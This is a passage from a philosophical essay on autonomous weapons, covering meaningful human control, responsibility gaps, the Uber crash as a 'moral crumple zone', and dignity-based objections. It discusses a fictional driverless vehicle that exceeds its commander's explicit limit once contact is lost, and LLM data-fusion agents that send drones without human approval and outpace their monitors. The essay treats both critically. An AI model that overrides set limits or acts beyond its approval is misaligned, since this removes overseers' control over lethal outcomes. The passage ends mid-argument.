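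The study doesn't offer one combination for all weapons, and it allows supervision to vary within a single mission. A munition may need less supervision while flying to an area than when it is armed and searching. This flexibility is realistic, but it means two governments could follow the scheme and reach different verdicts on the same munition. The scheme also sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable certainty". It works better as a list of what to check than as a definition of how much control is enough.

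### Control that many people share

Most of these theories are attempts to find a person who has control. Merel Ekelhof, in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), argues that such attempts often start from a misleading picture of how armies choose targets. Boulanin and colleagues take up her point that control over an attack may be spread across many people in a targeting cycle, some of whom finish their work long before anyone launches a weapon.

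In a planned air strike with no autonomous weapon, analysts identify a building, other staff calculate what size of bomb to use, a lawyer reviews the plan and a commander approves it. A pilot then flies above the clouds and releases a bomb that steers itself to the coordinates he was given. The pilot is nearest to the deaths in space and time, and only he can decide at the last moment not to release the bomb. But he may never see the building, and he may know less about the people inside than an analyst who went home the day before. Perhaps the organisation has meaningful control of the strike, and no single member has much.

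It is unfair to compare autonomous weapons only with a rifleman looking at one enemy, because much of the distance people object to in these weapons already existed in other kinds of killing in war. That distance can still be harmful. Boulanin and colleagues note that spreading control over many people may weaken each person's sense of moral responsibility, and an autonomous weapon can make that worse by removing the last person who could notice a mistake.

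The number of people involved is also an ambiguous measure, because extra people can either dilute control or strengthen it. Research by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke on human-robot teams led them to a formula for how many people should watch over a group of robots:

N(people) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1

One staffing rule calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload (the equipment a vehicle carries) and a safety officer. One munition with one payload would need three people, and a swarm of ten would need 21. Boulanin and colleagues cite this as evidence that one operator can't effectively watch the weapon, its surroundings and its targets at once. Too many people are also hard to coordinate. Three people with clear and separate jobs may have more control over a strike than one person doing everything, or than 30 people who each assume that somebody else has checked.

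Because control is spread out, some governments have drawn a more permissive conclusion. Under what Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Dutch approach, commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack, and the weapon may then operate without them. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this can work for targets that people have identified in advance, but they think it fails for targets of opportunity. Their main example is the loitering weapon, because the conditions that justified its launch may change quickly while it is still searching. The pilot also follows an earlier plan, but the bomb falls on a particular building within seconds of release.

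### Command by intent

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong standard for highly autonomous machines and propose "meaningful human command" instead. Their model is mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets them decide how. They argue that constant supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy, slows decisions and relies on radio links that an enemy can jam.

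The term comes from an earlier paper by the philosopher Kate Devitt, who compared instructions for an autonomous weapon to the advance directives that patients write for their doctors. The comparison fits long searches fairly well, because a directive may express what a patient wanted when she signed it and still apply badly to an illness she hadn't imagined.

Hepworth and colleagues' main illustration is a fictional rescue. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft can't reach him, and his commander sends him to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, which trade speed against concealment. The commander picks the middle one and instructs the vehicle to report back if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only workable detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but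 the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves when he hears about it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, a subordinate using good judgement within the commander's intent. The choice does seem sensible, but the vehicle exceeded the commander's explicit limit just when he could no longer object. A limit that a machine may relax when it loses contact gives a commander little control in a war where the enemy is trying to cut off contact.

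The story is also about carrying a casualty, and its lesson may not transfer to a strike. The commander could have ordered the vehicle to turn back after hearing about the detour. Suppose a munition is ordered not to search beyond a river, loses contact, and calculates that crossing it would serve the commander's aim of stopping the enemy's advance. If it kills a driver on the far bank, the commander cannot undo the death by disapproving afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues call for ethical guardrails and certification before use, and a designer could make some limits impossible to override, but a commander who relies on those limits to prevent a death is relying on control again.

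Their contrast between command and control also depends on defining control narrowly, as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory allows for delegation without a person standing by to intervene. A machine that reliably follows its commander's intent largely satisfies the theory's tracking condition. The proposal is therefore more a theory of meaningful human control in military language than a replacement for it, and its account of what happens when the machine misunderstands is less developed.

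### A minimum of human judgement

The opposite worry is that people may keep their formal role in a killing but lose their influence over it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines the use of agents built on large language models for data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted calls and other reports into one picture. Such an agent might match a radar reading of 45 miles per hour and a camera estimate of 38 to the same truck. It might also rate the evidence as too weak and send a drone to collect more without human approval. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have adopted such agents for this work, but she gives reasons to expect that they will.

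Her argument proposes a minimum that any standard of human control should meet. It can be set out like this:

1. Human judgement does its job in a killing only if it is a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome.
2. The information that reaches the people in charge is a large part of why a strike hits one target and not another.
3. When an agent merges the data, it determines what to look for, what to trust and what to leave out, and human judgement no longer explains those choices.
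4. So human judgement falls below the minimum, even if a person approves every strike.

This applies to the officer with 30 seconds. In the table he looks fairly near to the death, since he has the target's name, a specific intention and the power to cancel. Davidovic would ask where the name came from. She compares such a person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer told her about the suspect's gun but chose to leave out a video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but that omission explains the mistake.

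Davidovic considers the reply that people exercised judgement earlier, when they built and tested the agent. She agrees that a human need not decide at every step, but argues that the agent breaks a commander's goal into smaller goals and revises them as its memory and the situation change, until neither the developer's intent nor the commander's explains the result. She also doubts that people monitoring the agent while it works could keep up without another AI system to interpret it for them. With that help, they would be judging how well the agent was working, not whether a particular man was a fighter.

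The prosecutor example is more persuasive than it should be, because the police officer held back something plainly important. An agent might pass on everything that matters. Davidovic can reply that the agent's selection would still explain the outcome, even if the selection was good. But human analysts also decide what a commander sees, and older software also filtered data, using thresholds that people had set. Her argument works only if the agent's choices differ in kind from applying those thresholds, or differ so much in degree that human judgement no longer helps explain the outcome. That is plausible for an agent that sets its own thresholds as it works, but much less so for one that sorts video by date.

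The explanation also depends on the question. If someone asks why there was a strike at all, the officer's approval and his army's plans are a large part of the answer. If they ask why it killed this man and not his brother, the answer may lie almost entirely in the data that the software selected. Similarly, the crew's order explains why the munition attacked an armed pick-up, but not why it attacked this one. Davidovic's minimum is easy to meet for the general question but hard for the particular one, and she doesn't say which a justification has to answer. The battery commander who shells an unseen trench can't explain why those three soldiers were in it, yet few people would say that his judgement played no real part in their deaths.

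Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is worth considering but unrealistic. She recommends better testing, some safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She says those limits should depend on why we want human judgement, whether for safety, responsibility, dignity or the stability of institutions. These aims could easily conflict. If the aim is to prevent mistakes, a crew with a clear video picture, an abort button and no particular truck in mind might be better than an officer who has a name and 30 seconds. The officer might be better if the aim is to ensure that somebody has considered the victim as an individual, provided that he used the 30 seconds to do so.

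## Who is responsible when no person chose the victim

People often want a human near every killing because they think somebody should have to answer for it. The plumber died in his van because the loitering munition misclassified his pipes as a gun. On Davidson's account the crew killed him, but it is unclear whether anyone deserves blame.

### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*, which is about machines in general and mentions weapons only in passing. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they controlled. To have had control, they must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.

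With ordinary machines, he says, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user, because the user learns from it what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias gives the example of a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, he says, we wouldn't blame the technician or anyone else, and society would bear the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself, photographing the ground it crosses, recording how difficult the crossing was, and using both to choose its route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator can say that he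 gave no command, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it collected after landing.

Matthias expects more of these cases because some machines have to keep learning while they work. His example is a set of lifts in an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the lifts should learn to wait there, and stop waiting there once it ends. They learn by trial and error, so their programmer can't remove the errors without removing the learning. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that they will cause harm for which it can't justly hold anyone responsible.

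He concedes a lot in a footnote, where he says the maker of a lift might still be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but it is close to what the plumber's family would say. They would accuse people of using the munition over a town despite knowing it made mistakes, not of choosing the van.

The lifts also never stop learning, whereas an army can freeze a munition's software and test that version on thousands of pictures of vans before using it. Matthias objects that a statistic about how a machine usually behaves doesn't guarantee how it will behave on a particular occasion. That is true, but drunk drivers don't know whether they will hit anyone on a particular night either, and we still hold them responsible if they hit someone.

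### Sparrow's argument

Matthias doesn't claim that the gap makes it wrong to use learning machines. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes that claim about weapons. He imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine hasn't made an error. It knows they are surrendering and has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners is expensive or that it wants revenge for other robots. If a human pilot did this, we would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow argues that there is nobody to charge here:

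1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if we typically can't justly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We can't justly hold the programmers responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. We can't justly hold the commanding officer responsible.
4. We can't hold the machine responsible.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

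Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. If nobody has to answer for killing soldiers, he says, we treat them like vermin. He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the deaths and why they happened, and that the rules of war would have little effect if prosecutors could never identify who broke them. He accepts that accidents happen in any war and objects only to weapons that routinely leave nobody responsible.

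He excludes the programmers for two reasons. First, they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. Second, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

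Sparrow next considers the officer. An officer who fires artillery is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that the same would hold for an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable. But he thinks a truly autonomous weapon would choose its own targets, so the officer's orders would influence its actions without determining them. The officer could then be punished for a decision that someone or something else made.

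The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment must make it suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. If robots could suffer like that, sending them to war instead of soldiers would no longer spare anyone, because we would have to care about their deaths as we do about soldiers'.

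Robillard's dilemma rules out a weapon that makes its own decisions without being responsible for them. Sparrow answers by comparing such a weapon to a child soldier, who makes decisions that commanders don't fully control but is too young to bear full responsibility for them.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't cover the loitering munition. Sparrow says existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that can go astray, so he would treat the crew much as he treats the artillery officer. He also sees a problem with the approved strike. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets radar data and marks aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but Sparrow doubts that we can simply blame the pilot if the computer is wrong. The officer who approves a strike after 30 seconds is in much the same position.

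The third premise is the weakest. Sparrow holds that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But if someone gives a loaded gun to a man who has just threatened to shoot his neighbour, both of them bear responsibility for the shooting, although the gunman chose freely. The officer likewise decides whether to launch the weapon, even if he can't control what it does afterwards.

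Sparrow's remarks on mines also make the first premise less clear. He says that part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines is that nobody takes responsibility for who they kill. But someone can fail to take responsibility for a death and still be responsible for it. An engineer who buries a mine beside a path may never think about who might step on it, but we can still hold him responsible for burying it there.

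### Tolerated failures

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. Their example is the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in central Africa. They think the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him were obviously responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous job to someone who isn't competent is negligent, even if they are nearly competent. For example, someone who lets a learner driver take the car out alone isn't excused because the learner had almost passed the test.

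They do think that no one may be responsible when a child kills and the parents could not have foreseen it. But nobody trained and armed that child to kill, the way an army trains and arms a nearly autonomous weapon, so this is a good reply to Sparrow's third premise.

Simpson and Müller then argue that less sophisticated weapons can leave a different gap, in which someone is responsible but nobody is to blame. In their example, engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", the reliability it ought to have given its cost and the consequences of failure. If the bridge is marked for 5 tons and collapses because someone drives a 7-ton lorry over it, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood, nobody may be to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could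 have done more good elsewhere.

We have to look at many cases to tell whether a drug is within tolerance. Suppose a malaria drug is acceptable even if it makes one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. Then one patient's hallucinations don't show that anything has gone wrong. The company may owe him compensation, because it sold a drug it knew could cause them, but it isn't blameworthy if the drug is worth having.

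For weapons, this means regulators would set an acceptable rate of wrongful killings, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was tested for. Simpson and Müller mention one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants as a possible rate. If everyone did their job, nobody would be to blame for the civilians who were still killed.

A drug's patients expect to benefit from it, though, while a weapon seems to move danger from one side's soldiers to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller answer with a set of policies, partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman, for a population of 20 million:

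| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the rest | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but puts a million people in more danger than if the government had done nothing, and those people could reasonably object. G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. H would be fairer than G, but autonomous weapons can't achieve it, because they remove the risk to their owner's soldiers and leave some for the enemy's civilians. Simpson and Müller think that using these weapons can be like policy G, provided that the enemy's civilians are in less danger than they would be from an all-human army and the risk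 is as low as is technically feasible.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a weapon that makes each attack safer can also lead to more attacks. Suppose an air force would make 100 attacks with crewed aircraft, each with a 2 per cent chance of killing a civilian, so about two civilians would die. Autonomous weapons halve the risk per attack, but they are so cheap that the air force makes 400 attacks, and about four civilians die. Tests of each weapon would detect only the lower risk per attack. To apply the condition properly, a regulator would also have to know how many attacks there would have been without the weapon. That is much harder to find out than how often the weapon mistakes a van for an armed pick-up.

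Simpson and Müller suggested that robots could patrol areas of Syria held by Islamic State and attack only pick-ups with heavy guns on the back. A robot might still mistake a plumber's van for one of these pick-ups and kill the plumber. Calling the death a tragedy without a culprit would be defensible if careful tests had put the chance of that mistake at one in 100,000 and the crew had kept to the tested conditions. It would be a poor excuse if nobody had thought to test the robot on vans carrying pipes.

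### Control over a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders have more control than Matthias and Sparrow allow. By his definition, a commander has control over an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not happen without that order.

A commander who sends a weapon to bomb a particular building controls whether that building is bombed. But if she sends it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, she doesn't control whether it hits any particular target, since with slightly different traffic it would have hit something else or nothing. Himmelreich says she does control a "probabilistic outcome", which is that the weapon is on patrol and may hit some target or none.

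Himmelreich compares this to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and uses a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which one dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Himmelreich holds the killer responsible because he controls whether one of them dies.

If the probabilistic outcome is only that "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed," it occurs whatever the commander does, so she can't control it. But Himmelreich adds in a footnote that the weapon is deployed in each of the outcomes he compares, and the commander can control whether it is deployed. She therefore controls whether people in the region face a risk from the weapon. This claim is plausible, and such control is ordinary, since people control risks whenever they drive.

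Someone can be responsible for a risk without having done anything wrong. Himmelreich imagines the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the rescue is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team is answerable, meaning she has to explain her decision and perhaps apologise, but whether she deserves blame depends on the evidence she had and whether she was reckless. Himmelreich leaves open when a commander is blameworthy, and how improbable a death can be before it no longer counts as part of the risk she took.

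Answerability gives the relatives much of what Sparrow wanted for them. The munition's crew and their commander can say why they launched it, what they knew about the town and what error rate they accepted. They can't say why it hit this van and not the one behind it, but an artillery officer can't always explain why a shell killed one soldier and missed another either. Philosophers of responsibility have long asked whether an explanation and an apology are enough. Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement about gaps to how much importance people give to reactive attitudes, such as resentment, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*.

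### Responsibility without a responsible individual

The decisions that led to the plumber's death might all have been reasonable. One person chose the photographs, another set the confidence needed for a match, a third approved the tests, and the crew launched the munition where they were ordered to. Perhaps none of them did enough to deserve blame, though together they killed him. Several philosophers have proposed holding the group responsible. For example, Smith's *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* offers an account of collective responsibility meant for such cases.

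Taylor argues in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this approach is of limited use, because the existing models of collective responsibility either don't fit these cases or don't remove the problems that people associate with a responsibility gap. The people who worked on the munition may never have met or shared a plan, so it is hard to say they acted together. The army is better organised and might count as a responsible agent on List's view of groups, but it can't feel remorse or go to prison. It can pay compensation and change its procedures, and for some families that would matter more.

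Wood (2024) replied to Taylor that, despite the hype about autonomy, there will almost always be a human who is obviously responsible for deploying a weapon and for everything that follows. He is right about deployment, but "everything that follows" is too strong. The crew would not be responsible for the strike on the bus if a hacker had steered the munition into it and they had no reason to expect this. The idea of group responsibility has also reached policymakers. Miller (2025) addressed it in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, a note for a commission on military AI that the Dutch government had set up.

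### What would be bad about a gap

Most of these replies try to close the gap. Peter Königs asks in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) why we should worry if it stays open. He thinks people who believe in responsibility gaps haven't made clear when one occurs, and he rejects the worries that such gaps would have bad consequences and would violate the conditions for fighting justly.

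A hypothetical case makes his challenge hard to dismiss. Suppose an army can use a crewed weapon that will kill ten civilians through its users' carelessness, or an autonomous one that will kill five in accidents for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow's first premise, read strictly, rules out the autonomous weapon and leaves the army with the crewed one. It would be odd to justify the five extra deaths on the grounds that somebody was at fault for them.

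The autonomous weapon might kill more than the five people the example assumes. People take care partly because others will blame them if they don't, so an army that expects nobody to be blamed might do fewer tests. But this is a reason to investigate every death and punish negligence, which an army can do even if some deaths turn out to be nobody's fault. A gap in responsibility is most worrying when it benefits someone, because the people who declare a death an unavoidable accident may be the same people who decided not to pay for more tests.

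### Blaming the nearest person

If no one is clearly to blame, people may blame whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it.

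One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. They then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which made things worse. The operators made mistakes, but somebody else had designed the panel that misled them.

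The death of Elaine Herzberg is a harder case. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited another second because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent sudden braking on false alarms. Uber had also disabled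 the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

According to the board, Vasquez was looking down at a phone streaming a television programme until about a second before the impact. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the programme and had been checking work messages on another device. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

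Uber reached a confidential settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges. A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

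Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's description perfectly, because she had some control. She could have braked if she had been watching the road, as Uber paid her to do. But she had not chosen the one-second delay, disabled the factory brakes or decided that one person was enough to supervise the car. She can deserve some blame without deserving all of it, yet only she was charged with a crime. Uber's managers may not have committed one, since criminal guilt has its own requirements, but the case shows how easily people can assign responsibility to the last person who could have prevented a death.

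Armies could do the same thing deliberately. Suppose an army has a soldier watch ten munitions as dots on a screen and gives him an abort button. If one of them dives on a school bus, the army can say that a human was supervising it. But the soldier might have had four seconds to act and no picture of the bus. Adding him would have given the army someone to blame without making the strike any safer.

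### How near a responsible person has to be

Someone can be responsible for a death despite being far from it in time or place. The engineer buried the mine a year before the death and knew nothing about the victim, but he is plainly to blame if he chose a path that children used to walk to school. A manager who hid the results of a failed test might be more to blame than anyone on the battlefield. The recruit whom the crew tricked into shooting at an occupied truck was the last person to act and may have been looking straight at it, but he is blameless if the lie was convincing enough.

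Suppose a treaty required one responsible person for every strike. An army could comply by appointing a general at headquarters to answer for all its loitering munitions. If she had only signed a form, she would be another crumple zone. We could fairly hold her responsible only if she knew how often the munitions fail and where the crews will use them, and had the power to refuse. She would then be near to the risk, but she might never have heard of the plumber, his van or the street he was driving down.

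His family could then question her, and a prosecutor could charge her if she had been reckless. Anyone who still thinks a person should have been nearer to the decision to kill him needs a different reason. They might argue that someone watching the street would have noticed the pipes, or that no one should be killed unless another person has considered whether to kill him.

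## Whether it wrongs the victim to be selected by a machine

Suppose the loitering munition makes no mistake. It finds an armed pick-up, the driver is an enemy fighter, the law of war permits killing him, and a commander who knew the risks is ready to take responsibility for the launch. Unlike the plumber's family, the driver's family can't complain that the weapon was carelessly tested or that nobody is responsible. They might still feel that nobody should die because a machine picked him out.

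Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, treats this as a separate issue from whether machines can target people properly, which depends on technology that may improve. He says machines should not have the power of life and death over people, however good at targeting they become.

### If machines killed fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin thinks machines could one day obey the rules of war better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can take more risks to find out who someone is. It doesn't get frightened or want revenge, and it may combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave, which is often badly. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with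 dignity and respect.

Although Heyns opposes fully autonomous weapons, he gives an example that supports Arkin's case. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once because he is afraid of dying. A ground robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired at it. Over many such encounters, this could save many civilians.

Arkin's claim is more plausible in some settings than in others. In 2016, Robert Sparrow accepted that machines could reliably recognise tanks, aircraft or submarines in areas with few civilians. He thought it much harder for them to tell a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush.

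Suppose Arkin is right, and consider an army that would achieve the same military result in a campaign whether it used soldiers or autonomous weapons. All the numbers are invented.

| Deaths in the campaign | Soldiers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fighters | 900 | 1,000 |
| Civilians | 60 | 30 |
| The army's own soldiers | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,030 |

The extra 100 fighters are men whom soldiers could lawfully have shot but would have let go, perhaps because they were asleep or running away. The weapons attack every lawful target they find.

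Anyone who mainly wants to protect civilians will choose the weapons, and so will the army, which loses 40 fewer soldiers that way. But someone who counts every death equally will choose to send soldiers, because 30 more people die when the weapons are used. Arkin's claim is about obeying the rules, and the rules permit killing all 1,000 fighters.

Sparrow objects to using soldiers' actual record as the standard, because an army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other armies kill three. He suggests that the standard for deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians might be perfection, since soldiers can avoid making them. This is a good reason to punish negligent soldiers. But if the army is going to fight anyway, its choice still determines whether 30 civilians live, and anyone who opposes the weapons has to explain why that isn't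 decisive.

### A human judgement in each case

Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, offers one explanation. According to Asaro, individuals and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless people have determined that this is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". He wants a treaty to establish this duty. Heyns sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

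1. People have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds to whether it is justified.
2. Nobody can delegate a power they don't have.
3. So nobody can authorise a machine to use lethal force when no person has applied their mind to it.

Heyns adds that a death without such a judgement is arbitrary, and so violates the right to life even if the victim was a legitimate target.

The munition's crew could reply that they did apply their minds, because they considered the area, the kind of truck and the reports they had before launching. That is enough if each launch counts as one case. But counting each death as a case would mean that the battery commander who shelled an unseen trench failed in his duty, because he made no judgement about any of the three soldiers in it. Heyns takes a middle position, that someone has to deliberate at some point in the decisions that lead to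 a particular attack, but not before every release of force.

Heyns supports this with a comparison to the mandatory death penalty. Many people who accept capital punishment object to laws that require judges to impose it on everyone convicted of a certain crime, because the legislature then decides who will die without knowing their individual circumstances. Heyns thinks people who program or activate a fully autonomous weapon do much the same. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner.

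This comparison explains why the munition might be worse than the artillery. The battery commander decided about one trench on one day, with the latest report in front of him, while the crew decided about whatever truck turned up. But war has different rules from a criminal court. Heyns himself notes that commanders may target people because of their status or conduct, without showing that each poses an immediate threat. So the driver can't easily complain that the crew treated him as a member of a class. He has a better complaint if something about his situation should have made them hold back and they had left themselves unable to notice it.

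This argument therefore mostly requires a person to be close to the attack in time and to know its circumstances, but nobody has to know the victim. Heyns thinks a person might have enough control over a weapon that enters a building to kill an already identified commander, if it stays in a confined space and strikes soon after release. In the invented campaign, he and Asaro would reject the autonomous weapons if nobody had judged the particular attacks, even though rejecting them would lead to 30 more civilian deaths.

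### Dignity and "death by algorithm"

Heyns calls being selected and killed by a machine "death by algorithm". He holds that the right to life protects a dignified life, which requires others to treat each person as separate and irreplaceable. In his view, a weapon that reduces someone to sensor data treats that person as an object to destroy and leaves them no human to appeal to, even in vain. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* uses a similar idea to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

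The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks that people use the word "dignity" too loosely in this debate. He argues that it makes no difference to the people being bombed whether the bomber has a crew. Amanda Sharkey (2018), who also opposes autonomous weapons, doubts that dignity is the best objection to them, since other ways of killing in war are just as undignified. People under shellfire can't appeal for their lives either. A cruise missile is aimed at coordinates, which describe its victims less personally than most target profiles do.

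Heyns concedes that people under attack in modern war seldom have a real chance to appeal to anyone, and that the physical death is the same whether a person or a computer releases the rocket. The indignity must therefore lie in how the victim was chosen. If dignity requires that somebody considered him as a person, then mines violate it, and shelling an unseen trench probably does too. Heyns could accept that, and Sparrow remarks that comparing robots with mines may make people more uncomfortable about mines. But this version of the argument applies to anonymous killing in general, whether or not a machine selects the victim.

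The driver's case raises a problem for bans that cover only weapons that target people, such as the one the ICRC proposes. The munition didn't reduce him to data, because its target profile described a truck and it never registered him. Heyns thinks incidental victims are even more clearly treated as objects than intended ones. If he is right, these bans would leave out some of the worst cases.

Heyns also believes that people lose some of their dignity when machines kill in their name, because they no longer make the moral choice. *Crimes of Dispassion* similarly argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who kill as well as those who die. It says that moral restraint weakens when superiors authorise killing and when killing becomes routine, and that these weapons strengthen both effects. This is partly a claim about how soldiers will behave, so experience could show it right or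 wrong. It could be right even if the driver had no complaint of his own.

The victim's dignity depends on whether someone knows of him as a person and intends to kill him in particular. The rifleman meets this standard. The officer who approves the strike might also meet it, if he spends his 30 seconds thinking about the man and not only about the form. In the invented campaign, nobody considers any of the 1,030 people the autonomous weapons kill, so all of them suffer the indignity.

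Heyns acknowledges that he is asking people to give up a technology that might save lives, but he points out that we also refuse to torture suspects and limit mass surveillance, even when either might save someone. Torture, however, sacrifices one person for others, whereas in the campaign the civilians who face the supposed indignity are also the ones the weapons make safer. Many of them would surely choose the weapons if asked. Sparrow objects that such consent is coerced, because the army is threatening them either way. This is a good reason not to treat their preference as permission for the attacks, but it is still odd to defend civilians' dignity by choosing the method that kills more of them.

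### Killing for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two other arguments in 2015. The first is that no set of rules can fully capture morality, because people need judgement to apply rules and recognise exceptions. A machine that only follows rules will therefore sometimes kill the wrong person. This is a reason to expect mistakes, so it doesn't help the driver's family.

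Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other argument applies even to a machine that never makes mistakes. In their example, a racist who longs to murder people of a certain ethnic group enlists when his country enters a just war against an enemy from that group, and he kills only legitimate targets. He breaks no rules, but they think there is something badly wrong with what he does, because he kills for the wrong reasons. A machine can't kill for the right reasons either, since it has no moral reasons.

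But having no reasons is different from having bad ones. A bullet has no reasons, and this doesn't trouble anyone, because the rifleman has them. The crew's reason was to stop armed fighters from reaching the front. That reason applied to the driver, an armed fighter on his way there, even though the crew had never heard of him. If the munition is only a tool, the crew killed him for a good reason. If he had been a farmer who had just bought the truck, they would have acted for the same reason, but it would not have justified his death.

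The reasons of the person who launches a weapon can therefore be enough, as long as they apply to the people it kills. That requires a narrow order and recent information. A crew that sends a munition for ten minutes over a road that only fighters use can have a good reason for every death. The objection would be much stronger if the munition were an agent that chose targets for its own purposes, because the crew would then be like someone who sends the racist to war.

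The reasons behind an attack also matter when people judge it afterwards. The philosopher Linda Eggert imagines an autonomous weapon that destroys an arms factory and kills civilians nearby. If it was attacking the factory, the deaths may have been a proportionate side effect. If a hacker made it attack the civilians and the factory happened to blow up as well, the deaths were plainly wrong. The damage is the same in both cases, so investigators would need to know why the weapon did what it did.

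None of this helps much in deciding between the two ways of fighting the campaign. If the army chose soldiers so that everyone who died would be killed by someone with good reasons, 30 more civilians would die.

### Handing over the choice

Eggert uses the phrase "autonomised harming" for cases in which an algorithm decides whether to harm and whom. She asks whether people's rights against such harm still mean anything when the system that harms them has no duties. The difficulty can be set out in steps:

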